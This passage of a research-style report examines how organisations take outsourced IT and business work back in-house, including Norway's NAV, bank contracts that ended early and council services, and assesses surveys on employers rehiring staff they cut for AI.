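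Most areas moved from four main releases a year to releasing software whenever it was ready, sometimes several times a day. A supplier's representative estimated that even the smallest change used to take more than 20 hours of work, and could now take one or two. Backsourcing removed the negotiations that had caused much of the delay. But NAV also introduced a new technical platform and new working methods in the same years, so it might have achieved part of the improvement with its old suppliers.

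The evidence on quality and productivity is weaker. Users reported fewer faults over the five years to May 2022, but NAV had no comparable figures from before June 2017, and faults may have fallen because the systems matured. Among the interviewees who compared productivity with the years before, 20 thought it was higher, 11 lower and four the same. NAV had not measured it in either period.

Some old problems remained after the backsourcing. In October 2026 the Norwegian government proposed spending 332 million kroner in 2027 on modernising NAV's payment systems, according to Digi.no's *700 milliarder kroner styres med utdatert teknologi* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Ny rapport* reports that a review by the accounting firm KPMG found that NAV's internal controls over its IT systems were inadequate and that responsibility for them was not clear enough. The article does not link these weaknesses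 to the backsourcing.

### Whether NAV saved money

NAV took the work back mainly to cut costs, but its total spending on IT salaries and consultants' fees stayed about level from 2014 to 2021. It did get more working time for the money, as work on digital services grew from 1,400 to about 1,750 person-years (one person's work for a year). The share done by NAV's own staff rose from 39% to 72%. Lassenius and colleagues report that the average cost of a person-year fell from 1.8 million to 1.1 million kroner. They give this as a drop of 34%, but those figures imply a drop of about 39%.

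| | 2014 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years of work | 1,400 | 1,750 | +25% |
| Done by NAV's own staff (calculated) | 546 | 1,260 | +131% |
| Done by consultants (calculated) | 854 | 490 | −43% |
| Reported cost per person-year, million kroner | 1.8 | 1.1 | −39% |
| Total spending this implies, million kroner | 2,520 | 1,925 | −24% |

A fall from 1.8 million to 1.1 million kroner is 39%, or 34% with the most favourable rounding. The larger problem is that these costs imply that total spending fell by about 600 million kroner, although the same study reports that it hardly changed. If spending was level and working time rose by a quarter, the average cost of a person-year fell by 20%, from 1.8 million to about 1.44 million kroner.

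The change in staffing provides another check. As a rule of thumb, the researchers say a consultant costs two to three times as much as an employee. If both prices stayed the same, the shift towards NAV's own staff would lower the average cost by 20% at the twofold difference, which is consistent with level spending, and by 30% at the threefold difference. For the average to fall by 39%, consultants would have to cost about five times as much as employees.

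The cost and effort figures may cover different groups of people. The spending is for the IT workforce, but the 1,260 person-years worked by NAV's own staff must include other departments, since the IT department had only 850 employees in 2022. The figure of 1.1 million kroner is therefore best left aside. A safer conclusion is that NAV got about a quarter more working time for roughly the same money, with far more of it from its own staff. Even this conclusion rests on comparing 2021 with a year well before the takeover began, and an hour from a new employee may achieve less than an hour from an experienced consultant. The study does not mention inflation. If the amounts are in each year's prices, level spending was a cut in real terms.

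NAV spent considerably more on recruitment than before, paid suppliers to teach its staff and reorganised its IT department, but the study does not give a total cost for the reversal. The agency seems to have absorbed much of the expense, since its spending on salaries and fees stayed level during the takeover. It cannot easily work out the rest now because many teams stopped recording their hours and costs after the suppliers, who had reported both in detail, left.

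### How unusual NAV was

The researchers chose NAV because the Norwegian press already regarded its backsourcing as a success, and they mostly interviewed people who had taken part. They counted the backsourcing as successful once NAV was responsible for the systems and able to do the work, so it qualified even though it missed its main aim of lower costs.

NAV had several advantages that another organisation might lack. Its IT department could hire hundreds of people when most other departments could not hire at all, which caused resentment. It is by law the only provider of its services, so users would not have left for a competitor during a slow year. It had never stopped running its systems, and its suppliers' teams already worked on its premises. Relations with those suppliers stayed good, and they could expect more work from NAV afterwards. A supplier about to lose a customer for good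 would have had much less reason to spend months training its replacements.

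## Other IT and business functions taken back

Most other reversals are much less well documented than NAV's. Molléri and colleagues searched seven databases for studies of organisations that had taken IT work back, and got more than 5,400 results. Only 17 papers contained evidence they could use. Thirteen described 26 cases in total, and the other four were surveys or interview studies.

In two of the 26 cases, a company considered taking the work back and decided against it, and in one, a public body tried and failed. The other 23 ended with at least part of the work in-house. But 23 successes in 24 attempts is a poor guide to how often reversals work. Lassenius and colleagues point out that failures may go unreported, and that someone who does write about one is unlikely to call it backsourcing. *Analysis of a Large-Scale IT Outsourcing "Failure"* makes a similar point about outsourcing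 research, where cases with bad results "rarely see the light of day".

*Digitalization and IT Backsourcing* (Felser and Wynn, 2020) cites Thakur-Wernz's argument that companies are more likely to take work back when they are good at reabsorbing it and when the short-term cost is low. If so, the organisations that would struggle most may never try, and the published cases come mostly from those that could take work back fairly easily.

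Even the successes are hard to assess. According to Lassenius and colleagues, earlier studies relied entirely on what managers and other participants thought of the result, and none compared costs with benefits in figures. The studies did not say clearly how long the process took, though most described cases lasting several years. In one company, managers counted the reversal as a success, whatever it cost, if as many staff as possible moved back, the service continued and the handover happened on time.

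Only eight of the 17 papers reported outcomes, and none included the supplier's perspective. Two thirds of the negative outcomes that Molléri and colleagues list come from a single company. That company may have had an unusually hard time, or the researchers who studied it may have asked more about what went wrong.

### Large IT contracts that ended early

In December 2002 the American bank JP Morgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM, covering the bank's data centres, help desks, computers and networks and 4,000 employees and contractors. The bank ended the contract after 21 months, in September 2004. McLaughlin and Peppard (2006), in *IT backsourcing*, trace the decision to a merger with another bank, Bank One, which gave the new company enough scale and skill to run its own technology. The merged bank's chief information officer came from Bank One, where he had already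 taken IT back from IBM and AT&T. Bank One had hired more than 600 IT employees for that change, according to Wong (2008), in *Understanding IT Backsourcing Decision*.

The 21 months measure how long the contract lasted before JP Morgan Chase cancelled it, not how long the bank took to take over the work. There is no public figure for what the takeover cost. The bank also lost output, because employees who had moved to IBM and then back worried about their jobs and became less productive. Projects had stalled under the contract, and the bank had to catch up on them afterwards.

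Bank of Scotland signed a ten-year, £700 million contract with IBM in 2000, merged with Halifax in 2001 and ended the contract in August 2002. McLaughlin and Peppard put the cost at tens of millions of pounds, including the transition and the penalties for leaving early. The bank also had to rebuild its IT management and persuade staff who had moved to IBM to return.

The Australian bank and insurer Suncorp took back the IT of a company it had bought, GIO, from the supplier Computer Sciences Corporation. Suncorp says it saved 120 million Australian dollars and created 80 jobs. The two companies used very similar systems, and Suncorp could add the work to an IT department that already did the same thing, as JP Morgan Chase could after its merger. An organisation that has closed its only such department would not have this advantage.

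Exit payments are the one part of the reversal cost for which several public figures exist. Wong cites an estimate by Gartner that taking work back costs between 2% and 15% of the annual cost of the contract. The known payments were higher:

- Farmers Group, an American insurer, paid 4 million dollars to leave a ten-year contract worth 150 million. That is about 27% of the average annual value.
- Bedfordshire County Council in England paid £7.7 million to leave a 12-year contract worth £267 million, or about 35% of the average annual value.
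- Bank of Scotland's contract was worth £70 million a year on average, so even £20 million would have been 29%. This figure includes the transition as well as the penalties.

These cases show that 15% is not a safe upper limit, especially since the payments by Farmers Group and Bedfordshire did not include any rebuilding costs. They do not disprove the estimate, because the press is more likely to report expensive exits than cheap ones.

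Larger figures in the press can overstate the cost of taking a function back. The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's took its IT back from Accenture in 2005, after writing off £260 million of IT and supply-chain systems. That money had already been spent on systems that did not work as planned, so it was not part of the cost of taking IT back.

Most of the nine contracts that McLaughlin and Peppard list ended within about three years. Many of the people who had done the work before the handover were probably still available then, often at the supplier. The list therefore offers little evidence about organisations that want a function back after a decade.

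### Suppliers that gave little help

For *IS/IT Backsourcing* (2011), Butler, Slack and Walton interviewed senior managers at a company that had taken back its whole IT department. Most of the negative outcomes come from this case, which Molléri and colleagues describe. The company had about 150,000 employees, but it had moved its IT staff to the supplier and kept very little technical skill. Relations with the supplier had broken down, and the company kept to its chosen end date although the supplier asked for more time.

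The contract had no exit terms, so the two sides spent two months negotiating the handover. Meanwhile, the supplier tried to keep its most valuable people by taking them off the company's work. The company interviewed experienced staff to record what they knew, hired temporary managers and planned how to speed up the handover if the supplier stopped cooperating altogether. It also recruited many of the supplier's employees who were already doing the jobs.

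Daily operations continued, but the company had to suspend new development while it rebuilt its skills. A year after the knowledge transfer finished, the new department still did not fit well into the rest of the organisation. Leaving early spared the company a longer conflict but gave it less time to prepare.

*Understanding the process of backsourcing* (Kotlarsky and Bognar, 2012) describes two European cases in which the companies expected little help and planned accordingly. One made CDs and DVDs and wanted to run its own business software again. The other provided IT services and wanted to take back the development of a product from a supplier abroad. Both signed handover agreements early and took responsibility for moving the work themselves.

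The IT services company found it easier because it already had a team that knew the product. The disc manufacturer needed a lot of effort from motivated staff, as well as specialists on short contracts. It was lucky that a financial crisis had put many experienced people on the job market. One manager advised putting the systems in good order before moving them, because "taking over chaos is never a pleasure". The company kept its old supplier as a provider of IT services, so a business relationship can survive a handover in which the supplier helps little.

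A supplier can also charge a high price for its help, as one did with the telecom company that had taught it to make its products. A second telecom company in the same research looked for knowledge inside its own organisation instead. It ran workshops that brought experts and beginners together, but its chief technology officer said technical experts tended to keep what they knew to themselves. The company had to persuade them to share it.

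The only failed attempt in the review involved a large government information system. Petalidis describes it from personal experience in *Lessons from attempting to backsource a government IT system*. According to Molléri and colleagues, the agency wanted more control over the system and set up a team to plan the takeover. The team ran a pilot covering the stages of software development, from requirements to testing, and recorded the problems at each one. The team worked without the supplier, and the parts of the system depended on each other so closely that they were hard to take over separately. The team could not learn the system in the time it had, so the agency went back to the original outsourcing contract.

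This agency planned more carefully than many organisations that succeeded. The disc manufacturer and the IT services company also managed with little help, but the manufacturer could hire people who knew the standard software, and the IT services company already employed people who knew the product. Outsiders who know a system built for a single agency are harder to find. Ejodame (2017), in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in information systems backsourcing*, surveyed 120 British companies that had recently taken work back and found that success depended on how well the supplier could pass on its knowledge, as well as on the client.

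### Business processes

Some of the best evidence on business processes comes from Ejodame and Oshri, in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*. They studied seven reversals at five large companies, including three at the same bank. They sort the work by whether a newcomer could do it from a manual or would need specialist experience, and by how much the people doing it depend on other departments.

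The easiest work to take back needed little experience and little contact with other departments. A chemical distributor had paid a supplier for five years to plan and track deliveries to more than 100 places in Britain. When it took this work back in 2013, a team of five did it, and employees needed one day of training on the new software because they already understood how freight moved. The bank took back the processing of tax-free savings accounts after 11 years. It had no staff or systems left for the task, but its managers easily found and trained people because every application followed the same steps. The supplier had also automated the paper process, so the work was simpler than when the bank outsourced it.

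Handling the accounts of customers who had died was harder, even though the bank could recruit non-graduates to do it. A customer might have had a mortgage, a credit card and a life insurance policy, each managed by a different department. Staff had to find out whom to contact and in what order, which varied from case to case. The bank had outsourced the work in 1999, decided in 2010 to take it back and did so in 2012. The supplier's office was less than a mile away, and the bank arranged for the supplier's team to come and train the bank's staff. Managers admitted that they always underestimated the number of exceptions. Mistakes could also lead a bereaved family to complain to a newspaper.

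The bank's third process, checking cheques for fraud, needed specialists but little contact with other departments. Part of the work was following written rules and searching databases, but staff learned the rest through years of practice on the job. They had to spot tricks such as a cheque for £1,200 with the first digit written in disappearing ink, so that it could later look like a cheque for £200. The bank took the work back in 2010, rebuilt this difficult skill and ran the process for two years, then passed it to a clearing house that it owned jointly with other British banks.

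The other three cases involved data centres, which needed specialists and constant contact with other departments. A drug company had paid a supplier to look after up to 5,000 servers. It hired experienced people and ran a pilot in 2010 to test whether they could do the work without the supplier. The pilot succeeded, and the company took back more services step by step. But other departments were slow to find time for the project, and the team had to tell them how much their delays were costing. An insurer took up to 12 months to move its data centre from Asia to Europe, and a manager there said it was still simplifying its procedures years later. At a car maker, a manager said suppliers are much better at taking over work than their clients are. Suppliers do it for one customer after another, while a client may do it only once.

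Ejodame and Oshri place call centres in the easiest group because staff can often answer callers' questions from a script and rarely need other departments, but they did not study a call centre. Their description fits a centre that takes orders better than one that deals with disputed bills. The scheme is plausible, but it comes from the same seven cases it explains. Nine of the 14 interviews took place at the chemical distributor, and three companies provided only one interview each. The researchers did not measure costs or test whether the difficult kinds of work took longer to return.

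Councils have taken back several functions at once. Bedfordshire's contract with the supplier HBS included IT, call centres, human resources, finance and support for schools. A failed software project had left the council unable to file its accounts on time. The council blamed HBS, which denied breaking the contract, and they settled out of court in 2005.

In West Berkshire, the supplier, Amey, asked to end its ten-year, £168 million contract with the council after three years because it had not won enough of the other public-sector customers it had hoped for. The contract covered services including property, planning, human resources and legal work, and the two parted on good terms. In all the cases that Molléri and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, the client decided when to end the contract. Studies of organisations that chose to take work back may therefore underestimate how difficult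 it is when an organisation has had no time to prepare.

### Staff who move back with the work

The quickest way to recover tacit knowledge is often to hire the people who have it. In the United Kingdom, the TUPE regulations, which protect employees when a business or service changes hands, help with this because supplier staff who spend more than half their time on a client's work may move to the client with it. Information Age's *Outsourcing and then Backsourcing enterprise IT* adds that many do not want to move, particularly if the client once transferred them to the supplier.

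These transfers can be large. In Bedfordshire, 547 people moved from the supplier to the council, and The Register (2016) reports that the UK's driver licensing agency brought 300 staff back in-house. An organisation that recovers an experienced team this way avoids much of the work of rebuilding, but it still has to manage the team and provide its systems.

Suppliers may resist losing staff to a departing customer. At one chemical manufacturer in the 26-case review, the supplier had already moved its most talented people to other customers. A manager complained that the manufacturer had paid for those people to learn its business, and "now the learning curve is yours to pay for again". The manufacturer hired some of the supplier's developers when it ended the arrangement. Lassenius and colleagues warn that a supplier may become less willing to pass on knowledge if a customer recruits its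 staff, and may offer its best people more money to stay. NAV avoided the problem by not approaching its suppliers' staff directly.

The supplier's employees have little reason to explain their work to others if they do not know whether they will have a job after the handover. Companies in the review responded by offering better pay or conditions, and the company that Butler and colleagues studied set up a forum to represent the people who were moving.

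An organisation that cannot hire the supplier's staff needs another way to build a team. One service company had such trouble finding network engineers that it paid a specialist firm to recruit and train them. After six months the engineers became its employees. The company also trained a second person for every job, in case the first one left. A Scandinavian software company replaced its supplier with its own office in Ukraine. It brought four people from Ukraine to work with its developers for three months. The four then went home and started new teams. Both methods depend on experienced people who are willing to teach, and the Scandinavian company had them because it had kept its own developers.

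### Arrangements that only a crisis ended

Some organisations stay with a supplier for years after the arrangement stops suiting them. Law (2018), in *Breaking the outsourcing path*, studied a telecommunications company that had become locked into outsourcing its IT. The need to control the outsourced work helped keep the company locked in, possibly because supervising a supplier does not teach the client how to do the work.

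Crises in the organisation helped the company change course, as did a belief that earlier attempts to take work back had gone well. It also helped if the company still had some ability to do the work, if it had absorbed other activities successfully, or if power had shifted between its managers. Law's findings come from one company, so they do not show how often a crisis is necessary. But they fit the earlier argument that some companies reverse course only when their survival is at stake.

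Augustin argues in *Unlocking path dependencies in BPO decision making* that disappointing events are necessary to end a business-process contract, but that the client is unlikely to take the work back, or even change suppliers, unless it also commits significant resources.

An organisation can want a function back without preparing to run it, as the British government's experience shows. *Government outsourcing* (Sasse, Nickson and colleagues, 2020) describes growing interest among government departments, councils and the National Health Service in taking public services back. In 2016 the Home Office told The Register that it was building a strong in-house team for its main IT needs. But people familiar with the department said it was not building the team in a way that would let it take over the work Fujitsu did under a 15-year-old contract.

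According to CIO, Australia's customs service kept changing its IT contract a little at a time, apparently so that it could eventually take back the remaining work with little disruption. The supplier appeared content, since running a stable system was cheaper and less risky for it than making changes. An organisation can take work back this gradually only if nothing forces it to leave quickly.

### What quick reversals had in common

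The table compares the cases that give at least some detail about time, money or knowledge. A dash marks a missing figure or detail.

| Work taken back | Time | Money | Main sources of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight planning, chemical distributor | One day of training; total – | – | Staff who already understood freight |
| Savings accounts, bank | – | – | Manuals and process documents |
| Accounts of dead customers, bank | About two years from the decision | – | The supplier's team |
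| Server management, drug company | Pilot first, then in steps; total – | – | Experienced recruits |
| Data centre, insurer | Up to 12 months | – | – |
| IT, service company | Contract extended by 12 months; total – | – | Supplier's staff and a specialist recruitment firm |
| Whole IT department, very large company | Two months to agree on the handover; total – | – | Supplier's staff and temporary managers |
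| IT, JP Morgan Chase | – | – | Bank One's IT department and returning staff |
| IT, Bank of Scotland | – | Tens of millions of pounds, with penalties | Returning staff |
| Council services, Bedfordshire | – | £7.7 million to leave; total – | 547 transferred staff |
| Product expertise, telecom company | – | Large payment, amount – | The former supplier |
| Government information system | Failed to meet its deadline | – | The agency's own team, without the supplier |

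None of the 12 cases has a figure for the full cost of the reversal, so they do not show whether quick reversals were also cheap, or whether the organisations that paid most got their functions back sooner. The durations are also not strictly comparable, because a day of training is a small part of a reversal, while the two years at the bank include the time between deciding to act and acting.

The nature of the work seems to matter more than how long a supplier has had it. The bank took back its savings accounts after 11 years without great difficulty, whereas JP Morgan Chase suffered disruption after less than two. A long absence could still do a great deal of damage if the job takes years to learn, though it does little if a newcomer can learn the job from a manual. The two telecom companies, for instance, found that long outsourcing had worn away the skills they needed.

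Organisations that took functions back quickly or smoothly also tended to have people who knew the work from the start, whether already in-house, from a merger partner or from the supplier. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, but is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the same organisations often had other advantages. JP Morgan Chase had a great deal of money as well as Bank One's staff, and the freight planners had an easy task as well as experience.

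Having enough time also mattered. The service company found that its contract had no clear way out, so it negotiated a 12-month extension that included one, and used the year to organise itself. The drug company tested its new team on part of the work while the supplier still did the rest. The company with 150,000 employees set an early date and had to stop developing new software, and the government agency ran out of time. The agency's supplier was still running the system, so the failure left the agency where it had started and did not interrupt the service.

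## Surveys of outsourcing clients and of employers that cut jobs for AI

Case studies mostly describe organisations that succeeded in taking work back. Surveys can also reach clients that stayed with their supplier and employers that changed course without announcing it. They could therefore better show how often reversals happen and what prevents them, as long as the questions are precise and the respondents are representative.

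### Clients that stayed, switched or took work back

Whitten and Leidner (2006), in *Bringing IT Back*, surveyed 160 managers whose organisations had outsourced software application development. Of these organisations, 70 had stayed with their supplier, 54 had taken the work back and 36 had moved it to another supplier. They compared the three groups on service quality, the relationship between client and supplier, and the cost of switching. Poor communication, late work and a weak understanding of users were more common among organisations that had left their supplier.

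A third of these organisations had taken work back, but the share among all clients may differ. Managers who have been through a difficult exit may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it than those with uneventful contracts. Some of the managers had also already left the suppliers they were describing, which may have affected their view of the service.

Other surveys give somewhat lower shares. CIO's *Just Say "Know"* cites research by the consultancy Diamond in which 47% of companies had ended an outsourcing arrangement prematurely in the past year. Of those, 43% had brought the work in-house, or about one in five of all the companies. Deloitte reported that a quarter of clients had taken services back. But a company with dozens of outsourcing contracts is counted even if it takes back only one, so the share of contracts taken back could be much smaller than the share of companies.

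Poor service may make a client want to leave its vendor, but theory predicts that high switching costs can make it stay. *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* (Whitten, Chakrabarty and Wakefield, 2010) examined whether switching costs affect which of these three options a client chooses.

A later survey of 251 sourcing experts from around the world found, as the theory predicts, that clients were less likely to decide to take work back when switching costs were higher. It found no clear effect of service quality or of the relationship with the supplier, and no clear sign that the decision maker's own preferences altered these results. The result on service quality seems to conflict with the earlier finding about poor service, but many clients who get poor service may switch to a better supplier instead of taking the work back in-house.

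The link between switching costs and staying may also arise because managers who have decided to stay describe leaving as expensive to make their decision look sensible. To rule this out, researchers would need to record the expected cost before the decision, or use invoices and payroll data instead of opinions.

### Obstacles that sourcing advisers have seen

Von Bary, Westner and Strahringer (2018) examined the obstacles more closely in *Adding experts’ perceptions to complement existing research on information systems backsourcing*. They invited 60 specialists to an interview and spoke to the 16 who agreed. Most were consultants, and all but one worked in Europe. These specialists had seen many clients decide whether to take work back from a supplier, but consultants rarely hear from companies that never consider leaving theirs.

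The experts named much the same obstacles as those found in the case studies: a lack of staff and knowledge, high switching costs and too little help from the supplier. They also said that recruitment was difficult and that some companies were already struggling to replace employees who retired.

The trade press rarely mentions these obstacles. Von Bary and colleagues had earlier collected 173 newspaper and trade magazine articles about taking work back, and found very little on the reasons against it. Most of the articles reported on companies that had gone ahead, so a manager who relied on them would read about the gains but learn hardly anything about what had stopped other companies.

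The experts also stressed that decisions to take work back often depended on the personal preferences of the people in charge, a reason that researchers had mostly overlooked. Those people might have had a bad experience with outsourcing or want to show that they were changing something. A reversal is therefore weak evidence that the old arrangement had failed.

Many reversals also turned out to be incomplete. According to the experts, companies often took everything back amid a lot of publicity, then outsourced the more generic parts again, such as data centres and networks, and kept the work that mattered most to the business in-house. A survey would therefore record a full return just after the announcement but a mixed arrangement three years later.

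### Employers that refilled jobs they had cut for AI

Sponsors of surveys about AI have mostly studied reversal by asking employers whether they cut jobs because of AI and have since refilled the same or similar jobs.

The highest figures come from *AI-led layoffs* (2026) by Careerminds, a company that sells job-search help for laid-off workers. It surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, and more than three quarters said their organisation had laid people off because of technology such as AI. Of those organisations, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. If all the organisations that made such layoffs had cut the same number of jobs, together they would have refilled at least 26% of the jobs they cut.

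Most employers that rehired had done so within six months, and only 2.1% had taken more than a year. But everyone in the sample had made layoffs within the past year, so hardly anyone could have waited longer than that. The survey couldn't count later rehiring, so it may overstate how quickly employers reverse layoffs and understate how many eventually do.

In the Careerminds survey, bringing the roles back had cost more than cutting them had saved for 30.9% of organisations. Another 42.4% had broken even, and 26.7% were still better off. A heading in the report gives the share that lost money as 75%. That is wrong on these figures, though it is close to the 73% that either lost money or broke even.

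These answers allow a rough estimate of the reversal cost. An employer that cuts a job and refills it six months later saves at most half a year's pay and benefits, before paying for severance and the AI system. If it breaks even, it can't have spent more than that on bringing the job back. That is fairly cheap, but these employers changed their minds within months, while other staff still knew the work and former colleagues might still have been looking for a job. The estimate also leaves out the 30.9% that lost money, since they could have lost any amount.

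The loss of critical skills was one reason the layoffs had disappointed, according to 32.9% of respondents, and 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. A larger share, 54.6%, said the technology had needed more human oversight than they expected. An employer that hires people to check an AI system's work has refilled jobs without taking the work back from the system.

Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Among organisations that had cut jobs hoping AI would save money, 32% had to rehire staff. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed 300 HR managers in the United States in September 2025.

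The 32% must be based on well below 300 organisations, because many employers had made no such cuts. HRreview's *AI regret* describes an earlier Orgvue survey of 1,000 senior managers, in which 39% had made people redundant after introducing AI. If the share was the same in the newer survey, the 32% would represent about 37 of 117 organisations, with a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points either way.

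In the earlier survey, 55% of the managers who had cut jobs also admitted mistakes in choosing which jobs to cut. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* reports that the research firm Forrester found 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI, which may be the same result in stronger words. Neither figure measures how many employers reversed their cuts. A manager can regret a cut and leave it in place because refilling the job would cost too much, or because they regret how the company handled the cut rather than the cut itself.

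The staffing firm Robert Half got a result close to Orgvue's when it surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers. *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) reports that 32% of those whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* (HR Reporter) gives a figure of 34% for Canada, from a survey of 1,365 hiring managers.

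Robert Half gives two conflicting descriptions of its American result. *Navigating the AI era* gives it as 3 in 10 of those who eliminated positions later adding them back. *The AI hiring paradox* refers to "3 in 10 employers" that eliminated positions and later added them back, which would be a share of all employers. Suppose that a fifth of 2,000 managers worked for organisations that had cut jobs. Three in ten of that fifth would be 120 managers, whereas three in ten of the whole sample would be 600. The smaller base is much more plausible, and Hong and HR Reporter both use it.

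The lowest figure for job cuts comes from customer service, where AI agents are common. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Most of the others said staffing had stayed level while they served more customers. If this is typical, most service departments that use AI still have people who know the job, and could return work to them more easily than the surveys of dismissed staff suggest. They would still need more staff to serve the extra customers without AI.

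Gartner also predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will have rehired people for similar work under different job titles. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI. These forecasts are opinions about the future, although news reports often set them beside survey results. They also predict different things. A company that cut 500 jobs and refilled ten would count towards the half of companies in Gartner's first forecast but add very little to the 30% of employees in its second.

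### Workers whose employers wanted them back

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, surveyed workers instead of employers. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), it surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online in June and July 2026. Among the Americans, 19.1% said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, as did 13% of the British respondents and 16% of the whole sample. The survey counted invitations, so it doesn't show how many people went back.

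The headline of Hong's article describes this as nearly 20% of workers "replaced by AI", but the base is all American respondents, including those who had never lost a job. That makes the result very hard to believe. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19.1% would be roughly 30 million. James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that American employers made 1.9 million layoffs and dismissals of every kind in March 2026. At that pace, laying off 30 million people would take 16 months, even if AI were the only cause and employers asked everyone back.

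Hong also cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts job cuts that employers announce and attribute to AI. It counted 54,836 in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 176,000 in total. Many employers never announce their cuts, and some don't mention AI when they do, but the count would have to miss more than 99% of cases for the true total to be 30 million. Some respondents probably stretched the meaning of "replaced" or said yes to an idea that sounded familiar.

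The conditions workers set for returning are more useful, because they affect the reversal cost. Of those who said they had been through this, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees about job security and 40% wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their job. A pay rise adds to the yearly cost of in-house work, so it makes a return less attractive for as long as the rise lasts. If an insurer's adjusters cost 100 a year before it dismissed them and 110 once rehired, the price at which it would give up its AI agents rises by 10. Job guarantees make it more expensive to go back to AI later.

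At most about 325 people gave these answers, and the doubts about who belonged in that group apply here too. People may also ask for more in a survey than they would insist on after months without work. Forrester instead expects jobs to return abroad or at significantly lower wages. Both could happen, as an employer might pay more for a few experienced people and fill the remaining jobs more cheaply elsewhere. Cheaper newcomers would lower the yearly cost but need more training, which would raise the one-off cost of the reversal.

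The supply of former staff is also limited. In *U-Turn Layoffs*, Bramwell (2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of laid-off workers said they would return to the company that had let them go. An insurer that dismissed 40 adjusters might hope to rehire about 20, minus any who had already found jobs they preferred.

### What employment records show

Employment records avoid many of these problems because they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Visier, a workforce analytics company, examined records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies around the world. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to their former employer. The records cover 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang'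 back*.

The rate at which employers rehired people they had laid off had been fairly stable since 2018 and had recently risen a little, though Visier couldn't tell why. Employers were already rehiring some of these people well before they could attribute layoffs to AI agents, so some of the rehiring in the AI surveys would presumably have happened anyway.

Visier's figure isn't a direct check on those surveys, though, because it covers layoffs for any reason, most of them before companies used AI agents widely. It also counts only people who returned to their former employer, so it misses cases where an employer dismissed an adjuster and later hired a different one for the same job.

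The table sets the main results side by side.

| Source of the figure | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals with recent layoffs | Companies that refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut for AI | 68% |
| Orgvue | 300 HR managers, United States | Organisations that cut jobs to save money with AI, then rehired | 32% |
| Robert Half, United States | More than 2,000 hiring managers | Organisations that cut positions after adopting AI, then added them back | About 30% |
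| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | The same | 34% |
| SHL | 2,036 workers, United States and Britain | Workers who said their employer replaced them with AI and then asked them back | 16% |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees | Laid-off employees, for any reason, who returned within 15 months | 5.3% |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the gap between 32% and 5.3% arises because the first is a share of employers and the second is a share of people laid off. Suppose 100 employers each cut 20 jobs because of AI, and 32 of them later refill five jobs each. A survey of employers would find that 32% had rehired, although they had refilled only 160 of 2,000 jobs, or 8%. If former employees took 106 of those jobs, 5.3% of the people laid off would have returned.

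Careerminds' result is harder to reconcile with the 5.3% of people who returned. If at least 26% of jobs were refilled, newcomers would have taken about four out of five of the refilled jobs. An employer that refills jobs this way has its headcount back but little of the tacit knowledge it lost. It is also possible that employers reverse AI layoffs more often than other layoffs, or that Careerminds' respondents were unusual. Its figure is about twice those of Orgvue and Robert Half, which also surveyed employers, and the difference in wording doesn't seem large enough to explain the gap.

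All the sponsors have something to gain from the results. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, SHL and Orgvue sell tools for deciding which employees to keep, and Careerminds sells a similar tool and also helps dismissed workers. The numbers may still be accurate, but a company can choose whom to survey and how to word the questions, and is more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. Several of the reports end by recommending the kind of product their sponsor sells.

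Employers also have reasons to blame AI for cuts it didn't cause. NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs* reports that 59% of 1,000 hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money problems. In Orgvue's survey, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring. S&P Global likewise concludes that AI alone can't explain recent falls in headcount. If an insurer lays off adjusters because claims are down, mentions AI in the announcement and rehires when claims recover, it has reversed a layoff without taking any work back from AI.

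The reasons for refilling jobs support the same conclusion. In the American results that Hong reports, 40% of the managers who had reinstated roles said the jobs needed institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited higher business demand. Managers could give several reasons, so some will have named both. In Canada, 37% said their teams had never fully or consistently adopted the AI tools. Those employers had dismissed people before AI was doing their work, so the rehiring is weak evidence of how hard it is to take back a function that an AI system has run for years.

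Rehiring rates also vary by type of work. TechSpot gives Robert Half's figures as 44% in finance, 35% in HR and 32% in technology, with customer support lower. Finance jobs may be the hardest to automate, or they could equally be the easiest to refill, since a company can hire an accountant who already knows the accounting rules.

To measure reversal properly, researchers would have to ask how much of a function the AI system was doing before and after the employer changed course. They would also need a comparison with employers that laid people off for other reasons, to show how much rehiring happens without AI. The published results include neither. Klarna and Ford, the two companies that news reports on these surveys mention most, both hired experienced people while continuing to use AI.

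The surveys may also miss some reversals. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, says it is hard to know how common reversals are, and quotes an SHL executive who says companies often keep quiet about them. A manager might not admit to a reversal even in an anonymous survey, and a company that hires under new job titles, as Gartner expects, may not think of this as rehiring.

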